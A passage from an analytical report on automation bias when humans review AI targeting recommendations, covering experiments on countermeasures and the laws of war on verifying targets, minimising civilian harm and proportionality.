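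After the reviewer and the algorithm have each made a judgement, someone has to compare the two. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, used a system in which the clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. A similar system for targeting could show that estimates of 12 and 4 deaths differ because they rest on different assumptions about the number of residents. Reviewers would need to be able to check this summary, because it would also be automated.

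### Prompts and contrary evidence

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for example by delaying the advice or asking why it might be wrong. Gajos and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three such designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with the explanations. On average, they most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

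*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that designs that reduced overreliance on AI also made people follow correct advice less often, leaving no significant difference from people who had no AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that reduced overreliance the most were often ones people found frustrating or cumbersome.

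*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a less favourable result from a task more like targeting. In a study with 373 participants, three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients posed a risk of violence. The measures failed particularly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking. An armed force can't assume that all its reviewers will respond to a prompt as the designers hope, especially at the end of a long shift.

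Asking reviewers why a label might be wrong still keeps their attention on that label. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes existing forcing designs for this and proposes decision support built around competing hypotheses. A targeting display built this way could show the evidence for and against "rocket store", "workshop" and "home", and let the reviewer compare them.

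Jovchevski and colleagues propose two other tools. A reflection machine is software that displays questions about an output, such as what else could explain it or what context it leaves out. A defeater is a signal, built into the system, that an output may be unreliable. An "undercutting" defeater might be a notice that the photographs of a warehouse are three years old, while a "rebutting" one might show laundry on its roof. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias because they supply evidence against the output.

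They argue for both tools on philosophical grounds and report no trial of whether either one reduces automation bias. They accept that reflection takes time, that reviewers may learn to give routine answers, and that too many defeaters could overload people or lead them to ignore the signals. To discourage routine answers, they suggest making the follow-up questions unpredictable and specific to what the reviewer wrote. A rebutting defeater also works only if the system already has the contrary evidence. For example, it could point to laundry in a photograph, but not to a family in a basement that no sensor has detected.

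### Ranges and explanations

Giving a damage estimate as "4 to 12" instead of "8" would show that the expected number of deaths may exceed a cut-off of 10. None of the experiments described so far compared a range with a single number. The nearest evidence is a finding, cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), that people relied less on wrong answers when the AI began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depended on the wording.

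A range could also anchor reviewers, who might settle on its midpoint. A range that is too narrow will make a poor estimate look well founded, and staff can set the width properly only by comparing past estimates with outcomes. When most of the uncertainty comes from one fact, it would be more useful to state how the estimate depends on that fact. For example, a reviewer who reads "4 deaths if the houses hold 12 people, 12 if they hold 36" would know to check how many people are in the houses.

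Explanations are meant to help reviewers find mistakes, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* models reviewers as checking an output when the benefit is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies, with 731 participants in total, that fit this account. Explanations reduced overreliance only when using them to verify the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided.

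Several other studies found that explanations did not help or caused harm. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as labels, written reasoning or highlighted text. Tutors were less easily misled than online participants overall, but the difference was not significant when the explanation was written reasoning alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while showing sources helped people accept the correct ones and reject the incorrect ones.

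*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, found that radiologists got the best diagnostic results when the LLM's suggestions came with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. Targeting staff may face the same risk, because the false report about a Chinese ship also came in a familiar format.

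The most promising explanation for a targeting label is therefore one the reviewer can check quickly, such as a link to the frame in which the software detected a launcher. A paragraph on why the building resembles other rocket storage sites would be harder to check.

### Accuracy ratings and planted errors

Reviewers can't judge how much weight to give software unless they know how often it is right and in which cases it tends to fail. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a way to give reviewers this information. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a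 red, amber or green light.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more encouraging results, but the trial tested both cues together and can't show which one helped. The score covers both sound and faulty recommendations, so it doesn't show how much better the doctors became at rejecting errors.

The ratings came from three other language models. This check fails when all the models make the same mistake, and a green light might then make the mistake harder to spot. If three targeting systems had all drawn on the database that listed the school in Minab as a military facility, they could all have rated that label reliable.

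A general warning to be careful is easier to give, but it may do harm. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau gave people AI advice on classifying images and made the advice worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*.

An armed force could also plant known errors among routine outputs and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed, feedback they rarely get in war. None of the trials described so far tested this as a remedy, though researchers have used wrong advice to measure the bias. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with chatbots, feedback and payment for correct answers did not remove the harm from a faulty assistant.

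It would take many planted errors to measure a reviewer's performance. Someone who catches ten out of ten could still have a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and it would take 59 catches in a row to bring that limit down to 5 per cent. Staff would also have to make sure that no planted target ever reached an aircraft, and that reviewers could not recognise the plants by some telltale sign. The test should also include true but surprising warnings, to identify reviewers who have learned to reject anything odd.

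### Training

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school pupils eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong. Before starting, 19 pupils spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. The other 17 read only a short introduction.

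| Response to ChatGPT | Short introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong recommendations | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The small fall in the first row could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The increase in the second row was statistically significant. Pupils who read the short introduction followed correct recommendations 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 14 points for those who read the full lesson. With so few pupils, this difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the lesson helped them tell good advice from bad.

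The lesson did make pupils feel better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. An armed force that judged a course by asking officers whether they learned something could therefore conclude that it worked.

Other lessons have had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Puppart and Aru also cite earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. One of these texts warned people that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data. That warning told them when to doubt the system, which may explain why it worked better than general advice.

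Even substantial training does not make people immune to automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Those who received flawed ChatGPT suggestions scored significantly lower than those who received sound ones. Because all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. In the West Point study, cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but the researchers had not randomly assigned anyone to military training, so the training may not explain the difference.

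### More time and a second reviewer

Experiments offer little support for giving reviewers more time to look at the same evidence. Time limits had no detectable effect on anchoring in the river-length experiments, and the countdown did not make pathologists' negative consultations more frequent. Puppart and Aru's pupils who took longer to decide followed less wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. These are correlations, and the slower pupils may simply have been more doubtful.

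A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose each reviewer fails to spot 20 per cent of wrong labels. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only 4 per cent. But if half of each reviewer's failures occur because the footage they both see makes the wrong label look right, both will miss about 11 per cent. Giving the second reviewer separate footage or a local source would reduce those shared failures, whereas showing the second reviewer the first one's approval could increase them.

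Adding reviewers also increases wrongful rejections. If two reviewers each independently reject 10 per cent of correct outputs and either can block an output, together they will block 19 per cent of correct outputs. They could reduce this by discussing disagreements instead of treating every objection as final, though a junior analyst might then defer to a senior one.

None of the experiments described so far tested a second human reviewer with separate information. *More Isn't Always Better* comes closest, but it added AI advisers. It examined the pressure to conform as well as accuracy, and a second human reviewer could create the same pressure.

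### How Patriot and Aegis crews worked

The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify an aircraft or missile automatically, then either recommend that the crew fire or fire without waiting for them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare how the two services organised the people around these systems.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said Patriot training relied on "rote drills" instead of practice in judgement. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they could do this by hand even when Aegis was in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft might not be working properly.

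The comparison suggests that default settings, staffing and training affect how much a crew relies on software. It is not a controlled test, because the services faced different threats and a ballistic missile leaves Patriot crews very little time to decide. A handful of accidents also can't show which arrangement is safer, and both systems have had them. Patriot was involved in the 2003 shootdowns, and the Vincennes was using Aegis when it shot down an airliner.

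The 1991 manual also shows how one instruction can undo another. It warned that the identification equipment might be faulty, but then told crews that if they were short of time and had received no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A procedure therefore has to specify what happens when nobody can complete the check. Holding fire may be fatal for a ship under attack, but waiting usually does much less harm in a planned strike on a warehouse.

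In an experiment by Skitka and her colleagues, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, people made fewer commission and omission errors when they were held accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a separate tracking task did not have this benefit. Israeli officers said their superiors judged analysts by the number of targets they produced, and this experiment is a reason not to do that.

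### Why lower reliance is a poor goal

Suppose software produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, and reviewers approve all of them. After a campaign to make them more sceptical, they reject 100. If they choose those 100 no better than at random, they will catch about 10 errors and reject about 90 correct outputs. They now rely less on the software but make worse decisions. If one in ten of the correct outputs was a warning that civilians were present, they would reject about nine of those warnings.

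Losing good advice can make decisions much less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy below the level without AI.

Rejecting a wrong output also doesn't give the reviewer the right one. The pupils in Puppart and Aru's study rejected wrong recommendations 69 times, but found the correct answer in only 22 of those cases. A reviewer who rightly distrusts an estimate of 4 deaths still has to find out how many people are in the building.

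A force should therefore measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones, and report both rates separately for warnings about civilians. It might also require less evidence to heed such a warning than to accept that a building is empty. If a warning has a one in five chance of being right, and the attack would kill 10 civilians if it is, the expected toll of ignoring it is 2 deaths. Pausing briefly to check is usually worthwhile, unless the target is a launcher about to fire.

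The table covers only published work, and armed forces may have run tests that they have not released.

| Measure | Outcome tested | Population | Tried in targeting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | More correct answers, but the AI was always right | 130 online participants | No |
| Forcing prompts | Less overreliance in one experiment, no reduction in bias in another | 199 people; 373 in a psychiatric risk task | No |
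| Reflection machines and defeaters | Proposed without a trial | None | No |
| Ranges | None; only the wording of doubt | None | No |
| Explanations | Mixed, with some raising trust in wrong advice | Radiologists, tutors, online participants | Only in simulated strike approvals by Israeli personnel |
| Accuracy ratings | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher | 72 doctors | No |
| Planted errors | None as a remedy | None | No |
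| More time | No detectable effect on anchoring | 898 people in estimation experiments | No |
| Second reviewer with separate information | None | None | No |
| Training | No significant fall in overreliance after a short lesson; better-regulated use of AI after another intervention | School pupils; students in a science task | No; researchers only compared cadets with civilians |

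## The duty to verify targets and take feasible precautions

Armed forces' legal duty to check their targets long predates software that suggests targets. Its main written source is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. The treaty does not mention automation bias, so the question is whether armed forces can break its general rules on checking by ignoring a known weakness in human review.

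### What the treaty requires

Article 57(1) requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) argues that this is a duty in its own right, though many people read it as a statement of purpose that has legal effect only through the more specific rules after it. The duty covers "military operations", which include troop movements and other preparations for combat, whereas the rules that follow cover only attacks. If Quéguiner is right, a force may owe this care when it sets up a targeting system or updates its database, before anyone has chosen a target. *Principle of precautions*, a legal guide from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, gives the general rule that a higher risk to civilians calls for more care.

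Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and does not have special protection, as a hospital does. Quéguiner writes that a force need not own advanced reconnaissance equipment, but must consistently use the most effective means reasonably available to it. The rule governs conduct rather than results, so a force that checked carefully may have complied even if it hit the wrong building. Skipping the check may breach the rule even if the target turns out to be a military objective.

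The duty continues after approval. Article 57(2)(b) requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. An hour after a commander approves a strike on a building labelled a "rocket store", a drone might show children's bicycles outside. An operator who trusts the label may take them for a disguise. The rule works only if someone realises what the new evidence means, and automation bias makes that less likely.

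If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires forces to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places such as homes and schools. Neither article gives a percentage for how much doubt is enough. Wolf (2025) points out in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that forces can never be completely certain that someone is a lawful target, so they could hardly attack anyone if the slightest doubt were enough. But a high score from the software doesn't remove doubt. In the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, fewer than one flag in five was correct, even though the software found 90 per cent of the rocket stores.

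Quéguiner reads the duty to verify together with these presumptions, so a force in doubt must get more information before it attacks, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the law. He discusses reports that US forces in Iraq in 2003 attacked buildings where they believed senior enemy figures were, relying partly on intercepted satellite phones. Locating a phone does not show who is carrying it. He thinks such attacks are hard to reconcile with the law unless the force definitely knows who the person is.

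### States inside and outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed it. The treaty therefore does not bind the forces whose use of software is at issue in Gaza, Somalia and Iran.

Those forces still have duties under customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, part of a study for the ICRC, conclude that customary law requires constant care and feasible precautions in wars between states and in other armed conflicts. Wolf considers the duty to verify targets likely to be customary as well.

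Customary rules sometimes differ from the treaty in wording. The treaty requires forces to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Under the customary rule, as Henckaerts states it in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, they must do everything feasible to cancel such an attack. States have disagreed more about whether the presumption of civilian status applies outside the treaty.

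### What counts as feasible

A feasible precaution is usually defined as one that is practicable or practically possible given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) takes this definition from a 1996 protocol on landmines and booby traps. Wolf writes that lawyers typically explain "feasible" in Additional Protocol I the same way.

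Wolf turns the definition into a comparison by treating a measure as feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff, greater danger to troops or missed targets. The definition itself requires commanders to consider both but does not require one to outweigh the other, and there is no common unit for comparing a civilian's life with a day's delay. Under Wolf's approach, commanders must at least state what a check would achieve and what its drawbacks would be.

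Suppose an extra check would halve the share of wrong targets. If 20% of proposed targets are wrong, it would remove 100 wrong targets from every 1,000 proposals. If 1% are wrong, it would remove 5. The delay it causes might be justified in the first case but not in the second. For this reason, Wolf treats measuring the error rate as a precaution in itself. A force that has never measured it has little basis for claiming that a further check is not worth the delay.

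### Precautions at each stage

Most legal discussion of precautions against wrong targets has focused on the human reviewer. Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage where a civilian could mistakenly become a target. He uses press reports about Lavender and the tracking system Where's Daddy? as illustrations, without assuming that the reports are accurate. The table follows his stages.

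| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whom or what the force may lawfully attack | Lawyers wrongly treat a group of civilians as fighters | Gather more evidence about the group |
| Choosing a method for sorting people or objects | The method flags more civilians than another would | Use the more accurate method, even if it is slower |
| Choosing the signs that indicate a target | Civilians also change phones or addresses often | Measure the error rate and require a closer match |
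| Sorting by software, then human review | The reviewer accepts a wrong output | Add evidence that the software has not used |
| Identifying and locating the target | The phone is at home but its owner is not | Confirm who is there before attacking |

Care at one stage of targeting is wasted if a later stage is careless. NATO did not consider the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a lawful target, but bombed it in 1999 after mistaking it for another building. Errors can also accumulate. Suppose software is right about 90 per cent of the people it labels as fighters, and right 90 per cent of the time about whether a person is at home. If the errors are unrelated, only 81 per cent of its alerts will concern a fighter who is at home.

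Wolf notes that established procedures usually require only one of these two judgements. For example, a soldier who meets someone in enemy uniform does not need to know the person's name. But both judgements must be correct when software picks a name from a database and later finds the person.

The threshold for a match can matter more than how carefully anyone reviews the results. In Wolf's example, 99 per cent of people who show every listed sign are fighters, but only half of all fighters show every sign. If there are 1,000 fighters, a threshold that requires every sign will flag 500 of them and about 5 civilians. Suppose a looser threshold flags 800 fighters, but only 90 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. It will also flag about 89 civilians, and reviewers will have to catch 84 of them to bring the number back to 5.

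A reviewer can look at some of the software's data and judge whether the result seems right, which Wolf calls a plausibility test, or can consult evidence the software has not used. The plausibility test leaves more room for automation bias, because the reviewer sees the case as the software presents it. But new evidence helps only if it can distinguish civilians from fighters. The officers in Gaza who reportedly checked only that a target was a man had new evidence, but it could not show them that he was a police officer.

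Israel has argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which it says staff verify targets as they would without AI. This argument is strong if those staff use their own sources, but weak if they receive the software's label along with the file. Voss argues in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* that knowing how military intelligence works can improve protection for civilians, including when a force decides whether a target is military. Such knowledge can help staff notice that two reports rest on the same intercept.

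In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue that decision-support systems can do more than assist people. They argue that the systems reportedly used in Gaza have become involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement. They also argue that cognitive bias, system errors and speed can distort oversight. Because their case study relies on reported use, it is better evidence of how a process can fail than of what happened in any particular strike.

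### Whether reducing bias is itself a precaution

A force arguably has a legal duty to reduce automation bias, because the bias is foreseeable and some countermeasures are practicable. On this argument, a force that has time to use those countermeasures but doesn't can breach its duty to verify targets.

The bias is foreseeable. Pilots followed wrong automated advice in experiments in the 1990s, and the British inquiry published in 2004 found that instructors had taught Patriot crews to trust the system. A force can't know how often its own reviewers will make such mistakes until it tests them, but it can know the risk exists without an exact rate.

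Some countermeasures are also practicable, at least for planned attacks. Wolf suggests choosing and training reviewers with bias in mind, limiting their working hours and giving them enough time. He applies the same feasibility test to these measures as to any other precaution. They are compatible with the position of the ICRC, which accepts software as an aid to legal judgements but holds people responsible for making them. Wolf also cites the ICRC's April 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, among other works, on the need for precautions when forces use decision support.

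However, the conclusion follows only if the omitted measure would have improved verification. The improvement is clearest for measures that give the reviewer more information about the target. If a reviewer can open a recent photograph with one click, doing so is part of verifying the target, and no trial is needed to show that the photograph might reveal a mistake. A force that has time but lets reviewers approve a strike without opening the photograph would have difficulty defending its procedure.

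It is harder to show that a force breaks the law by omitting measures meant to change how reviewers think, such as prompts to reflect or short courses. Trials of these measures, almost all on civilians, had mixed results, and some measures led people to reject correct advice. Anna Rosalie Greipl writes in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) that safeguards such as extra time may help but are unlikely to be enough. She argues that the law assumes an idealised decision-maker who is rational and in control of the technology. If she is right, a force can't meet its duty just by appointing someone to approve each attack.

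A force may still have to take a precaution when the evidence that it works is weak. Commanders take many precautions that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, and a measure that needs few resources and has a plausible benefit can still be feasible, such as having reviewers judge a random sample of cases before they see the algorithm's output. But when the evidence is weak, a force can reasonably choose one measure over another, so it would be hard to argue that the law requires a particular prompt.

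An urgent attack may leave no time for a separate estimate. Quéguiner accepts that forces may need to assess a target that appears suddenly against criteria set in advance, but insists that these faster procedures leave room for practical precautions. If a launcher is about to fire, a crew might have time to check one camera but not to call for a second opinion. Urgency does not excuse a force from work it could have done months earlier, such as measuring the software's error rate or teaching crews to recognise a false alarm.

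The argument for human checking is also weaker when the software is more accurate than the reviewer. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. They would prevent 10 wrongful attacks but reject 98 lawful targets. If 200 of the 1,000 were wrong, the same reviewers would prevent 100 wrongful attacks and reject 80 lawful targets.

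The review protects civilians in both cases, because reviewers who can only reject targets can't add a wrong one. But when the software is very accurate, reviewers reject many more lawful targets for each wrongful attack they prevent, so a force can argue more strongly that the review is impractical. The force could lose fewer lawful targets by reviewing rejected ones again. Reviewers do put civilians at risk, however, when they reject a correct warning about them.

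### When software makes more checks possible

Wolf sees no inherent reason why a method that uses AI must flag more civilians than one without it. If tests showed that software found civilians whom analysts missed, the duty to use the most effective means reasonably available might even require a force to use that software. He quotes a summary of the duty from a report to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Under that summary, commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. The report was advice, not a tribunal ruling.

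Software can also make some once-impractical precautions feasible. For example, comparing thousands of targets with public maps might take analysts weeks but software only minutes. Greipl believes these systems could help protect civilians without making military operations less effective. But many of the benefits she expects involve decisions far removed from individual strikes, so her argument gives little support to using software to nominate more targets.

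Human Rights Watch argues, more pessimistically, that operators who can't see when a system's inferences are unreliable can't comply with the rules on distinguishing civilians and limiting harm to them. That goes too far if it means operators must understand how the system reached each answer. Analysts can assess an informant's claims by checking the informant's record and looking for independent confirmation, even though they can't see inside the informant's memory. The objection is much stronger when a force has neither a measured error rate for the system nor separate evidence about the target.

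Faster analysis helps civilians only if a force uses some of the time saved to check targets. If software cuts the analysis of a target from 60 minutes to 10, staff could use 20 of the 50 minutes saved to look for civilians and still finish sooner. If they process six times as many targets instead, each gets only 10 minutes.

### Speed that the attacker has chosen

Human Rights Watch argues that a force can't use AI to shorten the time for verification and then use the lack of time to excuse failing to take precautions. It accepts that feasibility depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but says the concept has limits. For this claim it cites an article by Dorsey and Bo, not a court ruling or an explicit treaty rule, so the claim is best read as an interpretation of the law.

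The treaty itself provides a good argument for that interpretation, because the duty to verify binds those who plan an attack as well as those who give final approval. Suppose ten reviewers work eight hours each, or 4,800 minutes in total. With 100 proposed targets, they have 48 minutes for each. If commanders introduce software that proposes 1,000 targets and require a decision on all of them that day, the reviewers have less than five minutes for each. Even if the reviewers do everything possible in that time, the commanders could still have breached their duty by choosing a pace that made proper checks impossible. Wolf's account supports this reasoning, because he treats the choice of method as a stage that needs its own precautions.

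But attackers nearly always have some control over their timing, so the claim would be too broad if it ruled out every limit they set themselves. A force may have to strike many launchers at once because the survivors will move or fire after the first explosion. The force chooses that speed in one sense, but the enemy's likely response makes it necessary. By contrast, a force that demands 1,000 strikes a day against warehouses that will still be there next week would lose little by waiting, so a shortage of reviewers would be a reason to attack fewer warehouses.

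Human Rights Watch's claim is therefore persuasive when a force could have slowed down, added reviewers or attacked fewer targets without a serious military loss, and less so when delay would have endangered troops or civilians. Investigators would need to know why commanders chose the pace, and they could not learn that from a record of how long each review took.

### What states have accepted about automation bias

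In the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the participating states agreed that they should train the people who use or approve the use of military AI. The training should help them understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding.

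The declaration could still matter in a legal argument, because a state that endorsed it would find it hard to claim later that it could not have foreseen the bias. However, the evidence that training works is weak, so holding a course would not show that a force had done everything feasible. Human Rights Watch criticises such initiatives for using abstract language about "responsibility", which it fears could obscure duties that states already have.

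States have also discussed autonomous weapons in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Automation bias is relevant there because an operator who supervises such a weapon may trust it too much. But the group's mandate concerns weapons that can select and attack targets themselves, so a rule from those talks would not automatically cover software that only recommends a target. A negotiating text would create treaty duties only if states turned it into a treaty, and only for the states that joined.

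A separate set of informal UN exchanges on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch urged states to use future discussions to work out how the rules on precautions apply to military AI. It also called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have put safeguards in place. Such a moratorium goes well beyond the existing duty to verify, which does not prohibit any particular kind of software. It is unclear whether the moratorium would cover a system that only warns reviewers about a school missing from the target database.

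## The duties to minimise civilian harm and refuse excessive attacks

Even after a force has verified that a building is a rocket store, Additional Protocol I restricts how it may attack. The force must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that endangers civilians least, and it must not launch attacks it expects to cause excessive civilian harm. Software can influence all three decisions because it often supplies the first attack plan, target ranking and estimate of civilian harm.

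### Choosing the weapon and the time

Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. Means are weapons, and methods are how they are used, including at what time of day.

Suppose the casualty cut-off value is 10 and the software proposes bombing a rocket store beside some shops at noon. The table compares this plan with two others that nobody asked the software to consider.

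| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the store |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 8 | 95% |
| Large bomb at 3 a.m. | 3 | 95% |
| Small bomb at 3 a.m. | 1 | 70% |

All three plans are below the limit, so the local commander has the authority to approve any of them, but the duty to minimise harm still applies. If the rockets will still be there at night and waiting has no serious military drawback, the commander must reject the noon attack, even if 8 deaths would not be excessive.

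Choosing between the two bombs is harder, because a failed attack may have to be repeated. The expected total is about 2 deaths if the force starts with the small bomb and uses large ones after a failure, and about 3 if it uses large bombs throughout. The small bomb is therefore the better choice, unless a failed first attack would give the enemy time to move or fire the rockets.

A reviewer can breach the duty to minimise civilian harm without misjudging any number. Suppose the screen shows an estimate of 8 civilian deaths and a limit of 10, and the reviewer approves a noon bombing without asking about other times. Across 200 such attacks, bombing at noon instead of at night would kill about 1,000 more civilians, even though every estimate would be within the limit.

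Anchoring can also make a safer plan look less worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer working alone would expect 9 deaths by day and 3 at night, but the software uses one occupancy figure for all hours and gives 5 for both. If the reviewer moves halfway towards the software each time, the estimates become 7 and 4, so waiting until night appears to save three lives instead of six. A commander weighing the lives saved against the drawbacks of delay might then wrongly decide not to wait. In general, a reviewer who gives the same software figure a weight of w in both estimates multiplies the difference between them by 1 − w.

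Software could also make this duty easier to meet. It can estimate the harm for every hour and every available weapon, whereas a planner in a hurry might compare two or three options. A display could always show the least harmful workable plan beside the proposed one. None of the experiments described earlier tested whether such a display would change what reviewers approve.

### Choosing between targets

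When a commander can choose between military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the commander to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilian lives and property least.

Suppose the aim is to stop rockets from reaching the front for a week. Destroying either a warehouse in a town or a bridge in open country would achieve this, but the warehouse strike would probably kill six civilians and the bridge strike probably none. If the software gives the warehouse a military value of 81 and the bridge 79, the bridge could rank 30 places lower on a long list. The two-point gap may be smaller than the error in the scores, but the ranking makes the warehouse look clearly preferable.

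A reviewer who works down the list may confirm that the warehouse is a lawful target, find its damage estimate below the limit and approve it before reaching the bridge. The commander would then attack the wrong target even if each check was correct. Grouping targets by purpose, such as "ways to cut the rocket supply", would make it easier to see that the warehouse and the bridge are alternatives.

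The comparison can be more complicated. If engineers could repair the bridge in two days, attacking it may not offer a similar advantage. Ambulances might also depend on the bridge, so an attack that kills nobody directly could still endanger civilians.

Software that finds more targets gives commanders more alternatives, so they should have to make this choice more often. That benefits civilians only if the force treats the list as a set of options. If it plans to attack everything on the list, the choice only determines who is bombed first.

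### Judging whether harm is excessive

Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) prohibit attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects. Lawyers generally ask what a reasonable commander, making sensible use of the information available, would have concluded before the attack.

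A reasonable commander who sees an estimate of four civilian deaths may infer that similar attacks kill about four civilians on average, if the method has performed well in comparable conditions and its inputs are current. The commander can't infer that four is the maximum or that someone has confirmed the target. The estimate also doesn't show whether four deaths would be acceptable for this target.

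Commanders have good reason to rely on a tested tool. Few could work out the effects of a blast on a row of houses in their heads, and they already depend on specialists whose calculations they can't repeat. They are legally expected to use the information they can get, so ignoring a well-tested estimate and guessing would be less reasonable than using it. However, the ICRC considers relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment unlikely to satisfy the obligation to assess all available sources. It recommends designing systems so that users can check an output against another source.

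The estimate also covers only one side of the comparison. As with feasibility, the two sides have no common unit, and the value of destroying a rocket store depends on what the enemy can do without it. The ban on excessive harm is closer to "drive with reasonable care", which needs someone to judge the road and the weather, than to a speed limit, which a machine can apply. Software trained to label attacks "proportionate" would compare a new attack with past ones, so it could repeat the mistakes of the commanders who approved them and miss what is unusual about the new case.

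De Wijze and colleagues' study suggested that human judgement is not a reliable standard either. A conservative limit built into software could stop some attacks that a careless commander would approve, but when an attack passes that limit, someone still needs to weigh the harm against the advantage.

Software that does not assess proportionality can still shape this judgement, because it selects the facts that the commander weighs. Suppose a display shows 20 people in a building and labels 8 of them as fighters, based on their age and closeness to weapons. The commander sees 12 civilians at risk and 8 fighters. If five of the fighter labels are wrong, there are 17 civilians and 3 fighters. The same errors understate the harm and exaggerate the advantage, so even a commander who reasons carefully could approve an excessive attack. Checking the total would not reveal the errors, because there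 are 20 people in the building.

### When a person is criminally responsible

An attack can break these rules without anyone committing a war crime, since most war crimes require proof of a guilty state of mind. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines what happens when an operator trusts a machine too much. He writes about autonomous weapons, but in one of his scenarios a person approves a target that a machine has identified, which closely resembles a reviewer's work.

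The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally requires both intent and knowledge, so to convict someone of intentionally attacking civilians, the court must find that the person knew they were civilians and meant to attack them. Judges may treat the fact that an attack was indiscriminate as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area. A reviewer who believed the label "rocket store" would probably lack the required knowledge.

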